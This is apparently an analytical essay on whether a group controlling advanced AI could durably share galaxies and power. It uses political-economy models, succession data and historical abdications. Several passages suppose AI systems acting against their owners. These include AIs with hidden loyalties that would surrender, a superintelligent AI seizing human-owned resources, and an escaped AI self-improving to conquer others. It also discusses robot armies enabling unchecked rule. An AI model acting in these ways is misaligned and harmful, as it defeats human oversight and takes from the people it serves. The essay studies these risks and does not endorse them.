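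Forethought suggests making commitments explicitly temporary to avoid locking in mistakes. A major new law or institution would lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renewed it. The period could also last until AIs had done a certain amount of computing, since a great deal of thinking might soon fit into one calendar year. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

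Those countries could have refused to join, but a controller's recipients may have no such choice, so what happens when the commitment lapses is crucial. If the galaxies go back to the controller after 20 years, the recipients have only a lease, and the controller will have no more need of the recipients when the lease ends than when it began. In Cox's account, by contrast, the king was the one who lost money when the time limits ran out.

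A controller could copy this by putting the time limit on its own powers. For example, its military AIs could stop obeying it at the end of each year unless the recipients voted to renew its authority. The recipients would own their galaxies permanently, but the rules about what they could do there would come up for review. This would let people correct many mistakes without giving the controller a regular chance to take everything back.

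But even a short period of power can be dangerous. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for a short time use that time to make themselves secure for longer. For example, a controller with a one-year licence could use that year to build soldiers that work without a licence.

### Giving up the means of taking it back

A controller's commitment is real to the extent that it has given up the means of undoing it. On this test, the arrangements differ a great deal:

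| Arrangement | What the controller would need to undo it |
|---|---|
| A public promise | A change of mind |
| A constitution that the controller can amend or interpret | A decision by its own board |
| An AI enforcer that the controller can retrain | Some computing time |
| An enforcer that changes only with the recipients' consent | The recipients' keys, or a hidden loyalty |
| Distant star systems that the recipients have settled and can defend | A war that it might not be able to win |

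The last arrangement relies on distance instead of anyone's honesty. If the recipients' ships have left so fast that nothing can overtake them, and settled star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks plausible, the controller can't take back its gift even if it regrets it. But until the ships are out of reach, the recipients still depend on one of the weaker arrangements, and those who want to live near Earth will never be out of reach.

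The controller might also give up the desire to take the galaxies back. Forethought thinks people will probably be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely one day. A controller could make itself want to keep both the division and this new preference, so that it would never choose to reverse the edit. Other people would still have to verify that the edit was genuine, and the edit would not restrain whoever held power next.

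A controller that gives up the power to take back a galaxy also gives up the power to enforce a ban on threats or cruelty there. It could leave enforcement to an AI that answered to neither side. That AI would need enough power to overrule everyone, including the controller, and people could correct its mistakes only if it let them.

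## Whether recipients need power of their own to keep their shares

The share a controller gives someone could be anything from a regular payment to an army. The difference hardly matters while the controller wants the division to last, but a great deal if the controller changes its mind.

### Four ways to hold a galaxy

Suppose the controller gives the worshippers one galaxy. They might receive only an income, with the controller's AIs running the galaxy and sending them what it produces. They might have legal title, recorded in an official register. They might have a vote over how the AIs use the galaxy. Or they might physically control it, with machines there that obey only them.

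| What the worshippers have | While the controller is willing | If the controller changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| An income | They spend what arrives | They live on their savings |
| Legal title | They can also sell or lease the galaxy | They can sue in the controller's courts |
| A vote over use | They choose what the AIs build | They can vote, but the AIs obey the controller |
| Physical control | They do what they like there | They can refuse, and fight if they have to |

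Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange proposals for sharing wealth along a similar scale. Philanthropy gives ordinary people no control over capital, and a universal basic income gives them very little, since they can influence firms only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state a shareholder's say in the firms. Under "universal basic capital", citizens own the shares themselves. At the far end, each citizen owns actual machinery and has a "kill switch" that can shut it down or destroy it. Trammell and Ho compare using the switch to going on strike.

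Most of the rights on this scale depend on somebody enforcing them for shareholders. Forethought warns that the chief executive of a company with AGI could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them. If the controller's AIs ran the worshippers' galaxy, the worshippers' votes would be no safer than those shareholders' votes. Against a controller, any right short of the kill switch would give the worshippers an income but no power to protect it.

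In a 2026 online debate about whether shares in AI companies might one day buy galaxies, one critic argued that property rights rest on force and are otherwise just entries in government databases. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A more hopeful participant replied that AIs might go on obeying national law and company rules, partly because the rich people in charge would have a stake in the existing order. This is plausible if many people share power over the AIs, but a sole controller can decide what the ownership records mean. Forethought suggests pushing for an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty forbids grabbing resources in deep space. That could help while several countries are still strong enough to object.

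People also disagreed about what owning a distant galaxy would be good for. One writer asked what anyone would do with Andromeda, and saw nothing wrong with other people owning galaxies as long as everyone lived well and the owners didn't turn their wealth into power. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario with equal, tradable shares of space, doubted that most people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the shares, and because some people would keep theirs so that new life there could worship them.

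At such distances, an owner could exercise even physical control only through AIs they had sent there. That control would therefore depend on whether the AIs were loyal to the owner or to the controller.

### Why elites share with people who can revolt

The best-known formal argument that lasting rights depend on power is about voting. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich gave the poor the vote in the nineteenth century to make their promise to share believable.

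To illustrate the model, suppose a country has 80 poor people who earn 5 a year and 20 rich people who earn 30. If the poor get the vote, they tax all income at 40 percent and divide the revenue equally. They don't set a higher rate because it would drive people into work that the state can't tax. Each poor person then has 7 a year and each rich person has 22.

The poor can revolt only in years of unrest. A revolt in such a year always succeeds, but it destroys half the economy, leaving each poor person with 6.25 a year from then on and the rich with nothing. The rich can try to prevent this by paying the 40 percent tax without giving up power, but they will stop paying as soon as the unrest ends. If the poor value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, and *q* is the chance of unrest in any year, these payments are worth as much to each poor person as a steady income of

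7 − 1.8(1 − *q*).

If unrest comes one year in ten, this is 5.38, so the poor would rather revolt. Taking the payments now and waiting until the next unrest for the vote would be worth about 6.15 to them, and they would still rather revolt. The rich therefore have to grant the vote at once to prevent a revolt.

If unrest comes seven years in ten, the payments are worth 6.46 and the rich can keep their power. Frequent unrest makes the promise of future payments believable, because the rich will soon need to pay again. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. In their model, people win lasting rights when they can revolt only occasionally and know that their chance will pass.

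### If nobody can revolt

When the chance of unrest is zero, the rich never pay the tax or grant the vote, and the poor earn 5 a year forever. Under a controller, the poor might not have even that, because they would own nothing and nobody would need their work.

The model also assumes that the rich can't take the vote back. Democracy costs each rich person 8 a year, so if they discount the future as the poor do, ending it permanently would be worth 80 to each of them. The vote is safe only if a coup would cost each of them more than that. Human soldiers may refuse to take part in a coup, but *Extreme power concentration*, an online survey of the problem, points out that robot armies would move power from soldiers to whoever controls the machines. People could then lose the rights they had won, because they would no longer pose a threat. Boix and Svolik (2009) similarly conclude that councils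 and legislatures in dictatorships help a ruler and his allies share power only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Rulers abandon these bodies when the balance of power shifts far enough.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that a state that could stop every challenge long before it materialised would remove a check on power that has shaped societies for millennia. Goldstein and Salib think the risk of revolution might not fall. New technology might make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens to buy. The AIs that kept order might also have goals of their own, and if they were poor, they might want redistribution too.

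Both replies are somewhat convincing when applied to an ordinary government, but less so when applied to a controller, which owns the laboratories and materials that citizens would need to make weapons. A controller whose AIs had goals that could turn them against it would not really be in control.

A better objection is that people often receive support without having much leverage. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to groups whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. But many of these people can vote, and the taxpayers who support them also make one another pay. If one rich person evades tax, courts funded by the others will pursue the evader.

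A small ruling group could work in a similar way, with each member giving to the rest of the population because the other members would stop cooperating with anyone who didn't. Trammell and Ho call this a "philanthropic equilibrium" and know of nobody who proposes relying on it, since the rich could end it by renegotiating among themselves. A lone controller would have no other members to restrain it, so recipients would depend only on its goodwill.

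### Trade or theft

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives a more hopeful answer. It models a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it.

The AI buys the zinc if humans can punish theft severely enough to make it unprofitable, and if punishing it costs them less than putting up with it. If the AI is too strong to punish, it never pays the market price in the next two versions of the model, but it may still take only part of the zinc. In one version, people who lose everything flee to a rival AI. In the other, they have nowhere to go, but they produce less because they expect to lose whatever they make. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets each year if it takes only a moderate amount. If it values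 next year at a fraction δ of this year, it takes the moderate amount when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, the AI holds back as long as δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

In the bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can protect themselves by producing only enough to live on until the AI pays in advance for more. If trading is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 40, the AI will pay in advance as long as it values later delivery at 80 percent or more of immediate delivery. In this version, the AI can't force people to work. Thompson considers slavery separately and argues that a patient owner would at least keep its slaves healthy enough to be productive.

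Thompson concludes that an AI would steal without restraint only if humans can't punish it, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. A controller meets the first two conditions by definition, so whether it would steal this way depends on its patience. A human controller might be less patient than an AI because it expects to die, although advanced medicine could change that. It might also care about the recipients, unlike Thompson's AI.

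But a controller's patience protects people only if robbing them would reduce what they produce later. Thompson argues that humans could remain useful even to an AI that did everything better, because the AI would have more valuable uses for its time than making zinc. This is less convincing if the controller can keep building AIs until it runs out of materials. It also applies less to the worshippers, whose main asset is a galaxy rather than their work.

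If the controller takes the galaxy and its own AIs run it equally well, it gets 100 every year instead of falling back to 10. With *s* equal to *S*, the left side of the inequality is zero, so the controller takes everything no matter how patient it is. A long-lived controller would have more years to enjoy the galaxy.

Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI would be a different case, because it would have little reason to steal. It might still harm people as a side effect, and they could try to pay it to stop. The lack of a reason to steal would reassure people only if they owned nothing the controller wanted, and a controller with linear values wants every galaxy.

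### Where independent power could come from

Recipients would be safer if the controller needed something only they could supply. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states give each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, so that only that citizen could activate that power or lease it to others. The paper argues that a government can later withhold wealth, whereas people with keys could withhold their computing power much as workers can now withhold their labour.

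This leverage lasts only as long as the controller can't replace what people withhold. Suppose citizens hold the keys to half of all computing power and go on strike. If the controller's factories can double the remaining stock in a year, the controller will have replaced the lost half by then. To keep their leverage, the citizens would also need keys to the factories and some way to stop the controller from building factories without locks.

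A kill switch is a stronger threat because it can permanently destroy what the controller wants. If seizing the worshippers' galaxy would use up ships and fuel worth 5 percent of its value, the worshippers could deter a seizure with a switch that would ruin more than 95 percent of it. But the threat might not be believable, because if the controller's fleet arrived and offered to let them keep a tenth of the galaxy, they would lose that tenth by using the switch. An automatic switch would solve this problem, but a false alarm could destroy a galaxy. It also wouldn't deter a controller that just wanted to stop what the worshippers were doing there.

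Recipients could instead defend their shares with AIs and weapons of their own. Suppose an attacker needs *d* times the resources of a defender to win. A recipient with a fraction *x* of all resources can then hold out against a controller with all the rest if

*x* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*).

If attack and defence are equally effective, the recipient needs half of all resources. It needs only a tenth if *d* is 9, and a thousandth if *d* is 999. Distance probably favours defenders, because attackers have to bring what they need across empty space while defenders can draw on the energy of nearby stars.

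Recipients who can help defend each other need less power of their own. Suppose *d* is 9, the controller keeps half of all resources and ten recipients get 5 percent each. One recipient alone would narrowly lose to the controller, but any two could hold it off together. This only works if the recipients are near each other, because help from another galaxy would arrive millions of years too late.

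To keep their shares, recipients would need to train their own AIs as well as hold raw resources, because AIs supplied by the controller might have hidden loyalties and surrender without a fight.

The ability to leave is another possible source of power. The rival AIs in Thompson's model take less from people to keep them from moving away. A sole controller has no rivals, but it could create some by giving several groups territories they could defend and guaranteeing safe passage between them. But the AIs in the model compete for people because people bring their productive capacity with them. Refugees whose labour was worthless would have to rely on the kindness of whoever took them in.

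### Whether protecting recipients means giving up control

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, distinguish power sharing from a "pure spoils transfer", in which a ruler hands out benefits but could easily stop. Saudi Arabia, for example, gives many citizens well-paid government jobs and expects them to stay out of political organising in return. The citizens gain money but no means of enforcing the bargain. Power sharing requires a shift in power, so that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler. By this test, a controller that gave away every galaxy but one and kept the only fleet would not have shared power.

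Once the worshippers can defend their galaxy against the controller, the controller no longer has unchecked power there. A gift will last only if the controller gives up its power over the gift, unless the controller's goodwill or some outside enforcer can be trusted forever.

The controller doesn't have to give up control everywhere, and how much it risks depends on *d*. If *d* is 9, a recipient with a tenth of all resources can hold out against the controller but would need nine-tenths to conquer the controller. The controller could then protect several recipients and remain safe itself. If *d* is 1, a recipient strong enough to be sure of keeping its own share is also strong enough to threaten the controller's share.

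Rulers have often faced something closer to the second case. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine, 2024) describes a 1979 agreement in Chad that divided the presidency, vice presidency and defence ministry among three warring parties. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government and had won by 1982. Medieval European kings, who were short of coin, rewarded supporters with land and ended up with hereditary nobles they couldn't control. For centuries, the Capetian kings of France were weaker than their most powerful dukes.

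This danger can prevent a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose a fight would destroy a tenth of everything, and the ruler has an 80 percent chance of winning it. The ruler can expect 72 out of 100 from a fight and the opposition 18, so both would do better with a 75–25 split. But if the opposition needs weapons to protect its 25, and those weapons would raise its chance of winning to 50 percent, it could expect 45 from a fight and would no longer settle for 25. Sharing power would then leave the ruler with at most 55, so it would rather fight now, when it can expect 72.

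In earlier work, Paine found that a ruler also has no incentive to share with a very weak challenger, because the ruler is safe anyway. A controller that has won is in the same position. It has no strategic reason to arm powerless people, and it has a strategic reason not to if arming them would make them dangerous. To do it anyway, the controller would have to care more about making other people's shares last than about keeping its options open. It may have enough goodwill to give people shares it can take back, but not enough to give them the power to keep those shares.

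### When a protected share shelters a tyrant

Even a generous controller might hesitate to make recipients invulnerable, because some might be cruel and others careless. A contributor to *Sense making about extreme power concentration*, an online discussion, worried that if even one in a thousand "AI Lords" lost control of their AI, it could improve itself until it conquered all the others. If each of a thousand holders independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 percent. A strong advantage for defenders would help contain an escaped AI, but it would also protect a cruel owner from anyone who wanted to intervene.

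In August 2026 a forum writer worried about plans for the United States and China to develop AGI together and perhaps divide space by population, because an enforceable deal could give a dictator permanent power over as many as 10⁵² future people. The writer thought this would be wrong even if those people's lives were good on balance, but allowed that dictators might not use their resources very efficiently for bad ends, in which case they might do far less harm than other people did good. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of one such plan, predicts that the deal will become more stable as AI enforcement improves and reliable lie detection makes cheating harder. That stability would be good for peace, but it would also make a dictator's territory more secure.

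A controller could reduce the problem by giving shares to individuals instead of governments. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, so if 100 galaxies were divided by population, its government would get 17. If the shares went to individuals, its leader would personally get almost nothing. But a leader who had power over the other owners could make them sign their shares away. Guaranteeing everyone the right to leave would help people who knew about it and had somewhere to go, but it would do little for digital minds whose owner had designed them never to want to leave.

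Protecting many owners doesn't necessarily lead to more tyranny on average than having one controller. Suppose 5 percent of potential owners are tyrants. A randomly chosen sole controller has a 5 percent chance of being a tyrant who rules all 100 galaxies, so tyrants rule five galaxies on average. If 100 random owners each get one galaxy, some will almost certainly be tyrants, but the average is still five galaxies. Even Bob, who thinks suffering does far more harm than happiness does good, should be indifferent between the two arrangements if he cares only about the average amount of tyranny.

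A controller that is sure of its own good intentions expects to prevent tyranny in all 100 galaxies if it keeps the power to intervene, and to abandon five of them if it gives that power up. But the recipients can't be nearly as sure of its intentions, or of what it will want in a thousand years.

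## Succession, factions and changing values inside the controlling group

A share that looks safe this year may not be safe for a thousand years. Suppose the chance of revocation is 0.1 percent a year. The chance that a share lasts *t* years is then

0.999^*t*.

If a share has a constant one-in-1,000 risk of being lost each year, its chance of surviving is about 90 percent over a century, 37 percent over 1,000 years and one in 22,000 over 10,000 years. Some plans for distant galaxies would take millions of years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting ten million years, a share would need a yearly risk of about one in a hundred million.

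The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. If the risk instead started at 0.1 percent and halved every 500 years, the share would have about a 49 percent chance of lasting forever. The risk might fall like this if recipients' ships were getting out of reach, or if respecting the shares gradually became customary.

Uncertainty about the risk also changes the answer. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million, a share has about a 50 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. A share that had already lasted 5,000 years would almost certainly be one with the lower risk.

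A ruler's promise of pluralism can fail because a new ruler takes over, because power shifts among the people around the ruler, or because the ruler's own goals change. A safeguard against one of these may not protect against the others.

### Why rulers pay insiders first

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) set out a version of selectorate theory in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. The *selectorate* is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders can spend money on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards for the coalition, and they keep whatever is left.

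Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If the leader needs the support of a coalition of ten, he can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. If the coalition has 100 members, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. Goldstein and Salib expect democratic leaders to keep spending on public goods in the far future for this reason. By the same logic, a controller who depends on ten people has reason to pay them directly instead.

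In Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a speaker explains that leaders give their coalition only enough that its members don't gain by defecting to a rival. Defecting is risky because a rival who wins may drop the people who helped. If *W* is the size of the coalition and *S* the size of the selectorate, a defector has a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the new leader's lasting coalition.

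A simplified version of the model shows what this means for outsiders. Suppose a ruler controls the output of 1,000 galaxies and needs ten insiders. A challenger can offer those ten the entire output for one year, including everything that now goes to outsiders, and will then choose ten supporters afresh. If *R* is the total output and insiders value next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, the ruler can keep them loyal by paying them a yearly total of

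(1 − δ)*R* / (1 − δ*W*/*S*).

If δ is 0.9, the results are:

| People who could fill the ten places | Output the insiders must get | Most that outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101 | 899 |
| 20 | 182 | 818 |
| 12 | 400 | 600 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 |

Any faction can use the outsiders' shares to win the insiders' support. When insiders are easy to replace, they accept little, and a generous ruler can provide for both them and the outsiders. When nobody else could fill their places, the ruler has to match the challenger's whole offer, and the challenger can promise them any galaxy the ruler leaves with outsiders.

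Recipients who can defend their galaxies remove them from this fund. If outsiders could hold 500 of the 1,000 galaxies against anyone, the challenger could offer only the other 500, and the ruler could give the insiders half as much. Small shares are also safer than they appear in the last row. If the homesteaders have ten galaxies, seizing them gives each insider only one more galaxy, and an insider with a little goodwill might turn that down.

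Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and become more autocratic when the elite is. A controller would have little to fear from the masses. If their argument holds, a controller that still had rivals in its own group would respond by concentrating power further, which would be unlikely to make outsiders safer.

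### If AIs replace the insiders

If one person commands AIs that never disobey, challengers have no one to bribe. Outsiders then don't need to fear factions, but they depend entirely on that person.

A small group is different because a few people might still matter a great deal. Suppose three founders run an AI project and any two of them can command all its AIs. Each founder has 200 galaxies, and outsiders have 400 in total. Two founders can gain 200 galaxies each by seizing the outsiders' shares, without taking anything from the third. They need only agree with each other, because automation has replaced the thousands of soldiers who might have refused to help.

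The founders could require all three to approve any revocation of the promise. One founder who wanted to keep it could then protect every outsider, unless the other two persuaded, bribed or replaced that founder.

### How autocrats lose power

Insiders are the main danger to most autocrats. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined how authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008. The data cover 316 leaders who left by unconstitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections and hereditary successions. For the 303 whose manner of leaving was clear, the causes were:

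| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik argues that no court can enforce a dictator's promises to allies, so the allies have to rely on the threat of a coup, as in his earlier model in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. But a rebellion may fail, so allies will sometimes let a small power grab pass. After several successful grabs, the ruler may be too strong for them to remove. For example, if a ruler needs five grabs and each has a 70 percent chance of going unpunished, about one ruler in six will complete all five.

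Svolik calls such rulers "established" autocrats, and calls rulers whose allies can still threaten them "contested". Established autocrats seldom fall to their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Qaddafi. A controller with loyal AI soldiers and no foreign rivals would have removed the dangers of invasion and uprising, and medicine might remove the danger of death from illness.

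A group that shares control could have the same problem. Ten people might promise galaxies to outsiders while they can still check each other, and one of them might later push the other nine aside. Svolik finds that committees with regular meetings and formal rules can help by exposing power grabs, much like the court in Myerson's model. AI could keep complete records for such a committee, but it could also help a would-be autocrat identify disloyal colleagues.

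Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2026), in *Political Life Cycles*, model this kind of sorting. A new leader takes support from anyone, then gradually discovers which supporters to distrust and replaces them. If a fraction *a* of supporters are trustworthy at the start and the leader spots each of the others with probability *q* per year, the trustworthy fraction after *t* years is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)^*t*).

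If *a* is a half and *q* is 0.2, the fraction reaches 90 percent after ten years. If AI surveillance raised *q* to 0.8, it would reach 96 percent after two years. Supporters who survive the sorting expect to keep their places, so they become more loyal, and the leader can give everyone less.

Melnick and colleagues tested this on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, allowing for differences between countries and years. Between a leader's first and tenth years, public goods provision fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation and freedom of assembly by about a fifth. The size of the coalition mattered far more than time in office. In a stricter test that compared each leader only with their own record in other years, the findings on assembly and torture remained statistically significant, but the others did not.

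In the model, a long-serving leader is less likely to lose power than a new one. The leader therefore has less need to be generous and treats outsiders worse, even though the leader's values haven't changed. This is a reason to doubt that the risk of revocation would fall steadily with time.

### When the ruler dies

When a ruler dies, all the ruler's promises depend on a successor who may not have made them. *The perennial problem of succession* (Oxford University Press, 2022) describes how a monarch's death in Europe between 1000 and 1800 brought insecurity, and often civil or international war, until a successor was firmly on the throne.

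Autocrats have trouble planning their succession. Without a named heir, supporters can't count on any reward after the ruler dies, so they prepare for a struggle. Naming an heir gives them someone to rally around, but the heir then has a motive to take over early. The economist Gordon Tullock suggested that primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, solves both problems, because a son is usually young enough to wait.

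In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted as overthrown any monarch who was murdered or forced to abdicate by domestic enemies, or who died in a civil war.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Overthrown | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
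| Election, usually by the elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Strong kings may have been the ones who managed to introduce primogeniture, which would make it a sign of security instead of a cause. Kokkonen and Sundell tried to allow for this by adjusting for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Monarchs under primogeniture still had a 63 percent lower risk of overthrow than elected ones. The risk was 66 percent lower when they compared each state only with itself at other times. This comparison rules out lasting differences between states as the explanation, but states may still have adopted primogeniture just as their kings were growing stronger.

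The heir's age seems to matter too. Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to lose the throne to domestic enemies as those whose sons did. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises a later book by Kokkonen, Sundell and Jørgen Møller, which covers 27 monarchies and links primogeniture to fewer succession wars, fewer coups and longer-lasting dynasties.

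These studies measure how long rulers lasted, not how long they kept their promises to outsiders, though each new ruler could break the old ruler's promises. At the average reigns in the table, 1,000 years would bring about 46 handovers under primogeniture and 110 under inheritance by brothers. If each new ruler had a 2 percent chance of revoking a share, the share would have a 39 percent chance of surviving 46 handovers and an 11 percent chance of surviving 110. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent is therefore about what one would expect from a line of kings who nearly all kept their predecessors' promises.

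Medicine that stopped ageing would reduce the number of handovers, but it would also undo Tullock's solution. A prince who wants to rule can wait 30 years for his father to die, but he would have to overthrow a father who didn't age. An ageless controller would probably be safest with no heir, but then an accident could set off the struggle that primogeniture prevented.

### When the same ruler changes

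A ruler who controls artificial superintelligence (ASI) may stop wanting what they once promised, even if they never die and fear nobody. Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that such changes would mostly be for the better.

Herd thinks that past rulers did most of their harm because they were frightened, wanted scarce resources or had bad information. Under Khrushchev, for example, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. A controller with an honest superintelligent adviser wouldn't be fooled by such a promise, and wouldn't need to rob anyone to be rich. Herd believes that most people wish others more good than harm, and that this goodwill would prevail over centuries of safety and reflection. Even someone who began selfishly might become generous,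 since being remembered as a hero would be as easy as being remembered as a villain.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one secure ruler at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance that a likely candidate would be truly horrible at 1 to 10 percent. Herd acknowledges that these are guesses, because nobody has ever held such secure power.

Flattery is the obvious threat to this hope. Herd expects a very capable AI to flatter a ruler only on request, and thinks the ruler would remember asking. Herd's opponent in an online debate replied that rulers have always wanted yes-men and would choose an AI that agreed with them. The ruler might then drift towards seeing other people as less important, or even less real. Forethought also warns that nobody around a sole ruler would be independent enough to argue. And a ruler who keeps switching to whichever adviser is more pleasant will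 end up with a flatterer without ever asking for one.

The opponent's main historical example was Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. Since the same man ruled both, the opponent attributed the difference to how much power he had over each. But Leopold also wanted the Congo's rubber, so the case fits Herd's explanation too.

Leaders who have been in office longer are usually more secure, but Melnick and colleagues found that they provide fewer public goods and freedoms, which counts somewhat against Herd. Herd could reply that even a long-serving president can lose everything, and the effects are small. Still, the findings suggest that a moderate increase in security doesn't make leaders kinder.

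A ruler who lives longer has more time both to improve and to go wrong. The ruler might one day ask the AI for help in becoming wiser, but might first ask for a change of mind that rules out any later one, such as a religious certainty. If the yearly chance of asking for wisdom is 1 percent and the yearly chance of asking for the irreversible change is 3 percent, the ruler would ask for wisdom first only about a quarter of the time, however long the ruler lives.

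Suppose instead that a ruler can change back and forth. Each year a generous ruler has a 0.1 percent chance of turning selfish, and a selfish one has a 0.2 percent chance of turning generous. In the long run the ruler is generous two-thirds of the time. This is good for people who begin with nothing, since they will probably receive something eventually. It is much worse for the worshippers if they already have a galaxy, because they still have only a 37 percent chance of keeping it without a break for 1,000 years, and a selfish period lasts 500 years on average. If the ruler converts their temples to another use during that time, becoming generous again won't bring back the people who lived there.

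Herd also expects secure rulers to avoid binding themselves, because they would have to give up freedom to do so. A selfish ruler who keeps that freedom can become generous later, but can also go on to take back everything they have given.

### What AI might preserve

*Extreme power concentration* warns that AI could make regimes more stable than any before them. Whether that stability would help the recipients depends on what stays the same.

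| What AI preserves | Dangers it removes | Dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's life | Natural death and the handover after it | Coups and changes of mind |
| The ruler's power | Coups | Death and changes of mind |
| The ruler's original values | Changes of mind | Death, coups and faults in those values |
| The promise itself | All three, while the enforcer works | Mistakes in the promise |

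In an illustrative split of the 0.1 percent yearly risk, succession accounts for 0.05 percentage points, factions for 0.03 and changes in the ruler's values for 0.02. If the ruler stops ageing and this removes all the succession risk, a share's chance of lasting 1,000 years rises from 37 to 61 percent, but its chance of lasting 10,000 years is still under 1 percent. If loyal AI soldiers also make coups impossible, only the risk from changes in the ruler's values remains, and the chances rise to 82 and 14 percent.

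An AI could guard against changes in the founder's values by keeping an exact record of them and holding the founder to it. That would stop flattery or boredom from making a generous founder less generous, but it would also stop a selfish founder from improving. An AI-enforced constitution could preserve the promise of pluralism while letting the founder's other values change, though the ruler would have to accept being overruled by the AI.

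A ruler has more reason to build the AI in the second row of the table, which protects the ruler's power whatever the ruler decides. Goldstein and Salib worry that long-lived dictators could entrench bad policies for longer. In the past, people who lost their land to a king could hope the next king would treat them better, but they can't hope for that if AI keeps the same ruler alive and in power.

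## Dominant powers that shared or gave up their advantage

Rulers and states have sometimes given away power that they could have kept, at least for a while. These cases are the closest thing to evidence about what a controller might do. They differ in how dominant the ruler or state was, what it gave up, what it risked by refusing, and whether it could later take the power back. A ruler who was about to lose power anyway, or who could take it back a year later, is a poor guide to a controller that shares power permanently.

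### Rulers who stepped down

The Roman general Sulla won a civil war and became dictator in 82 BC with no limit on his term. Three years later he resigned. In *Civil Wars*, the historian Appian marvelled that Sulla gave up so much power when "nobody was troubling him". This was partly because Sulla had published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. Appian counted nearly 40 senators and about 1,600 knights, the wealthy class below the senators, on these lists. After resigning, Sulla walked to the forum as a private citizen, and Appian thought people's lingering awe of his rule kept him safe.

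Sulla left power to a Senate that he had packed with supporters. He had stripped the tribunes, who spoke for ordinary citizens, of most of their powers, and had barred the sons of the men on his proscription lists from office. So he gave up his own position without sharing much power with people who disagreed with him. His arrangements didn't last, and two of his former commanders, Pompey and Crassus, restored the tribunes' powers in 70 BC.

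The Roman emperor Diocletian made Maximian co-emperor in 286 and added two junior emperors in 293, because one man couldn't command armies on several distant frontiers at once. In 305, after a serious illness, he retired and made Maximian retire too. The remaining emperors and their rivals were soon at war, and by 324 Constantine ruled alone.

George Washington resigned as commander of the American army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. He could probably have kept more power, but he was never close to controlling the country. Congress could barely pay his army in 1783, and the states had their own militias. His example lasted unusually long, since no president won a third term until 1940, although no law forbade it.

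Bhutan may be the modern case in which a ruler gave up power under the least pressure. In 2005 King Jigme Singye Wangchuck announced that the country would hold parliamentary elections. He abdicated in favour of his son the next year, and under the 2008 constitution parliament can remove a king if voters approve in a referendum. Many of his subjects would have preferred him to go on ruling, but he had also watched a Maoist rebellion bring down royal rule in neighbouring Nepal. Around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, whom his government had driven from the country in the early 1990s, had no vote in the new democracy.

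### The United States after 1945

In 1945 the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods and was the only country with atomic bombs. It then spent about $13 billion over four years to rebuild Western Europe through the Marshall Plan, or a little over 1 percent of its national income each year. In 1949 it promised to defend its allies through NATO.

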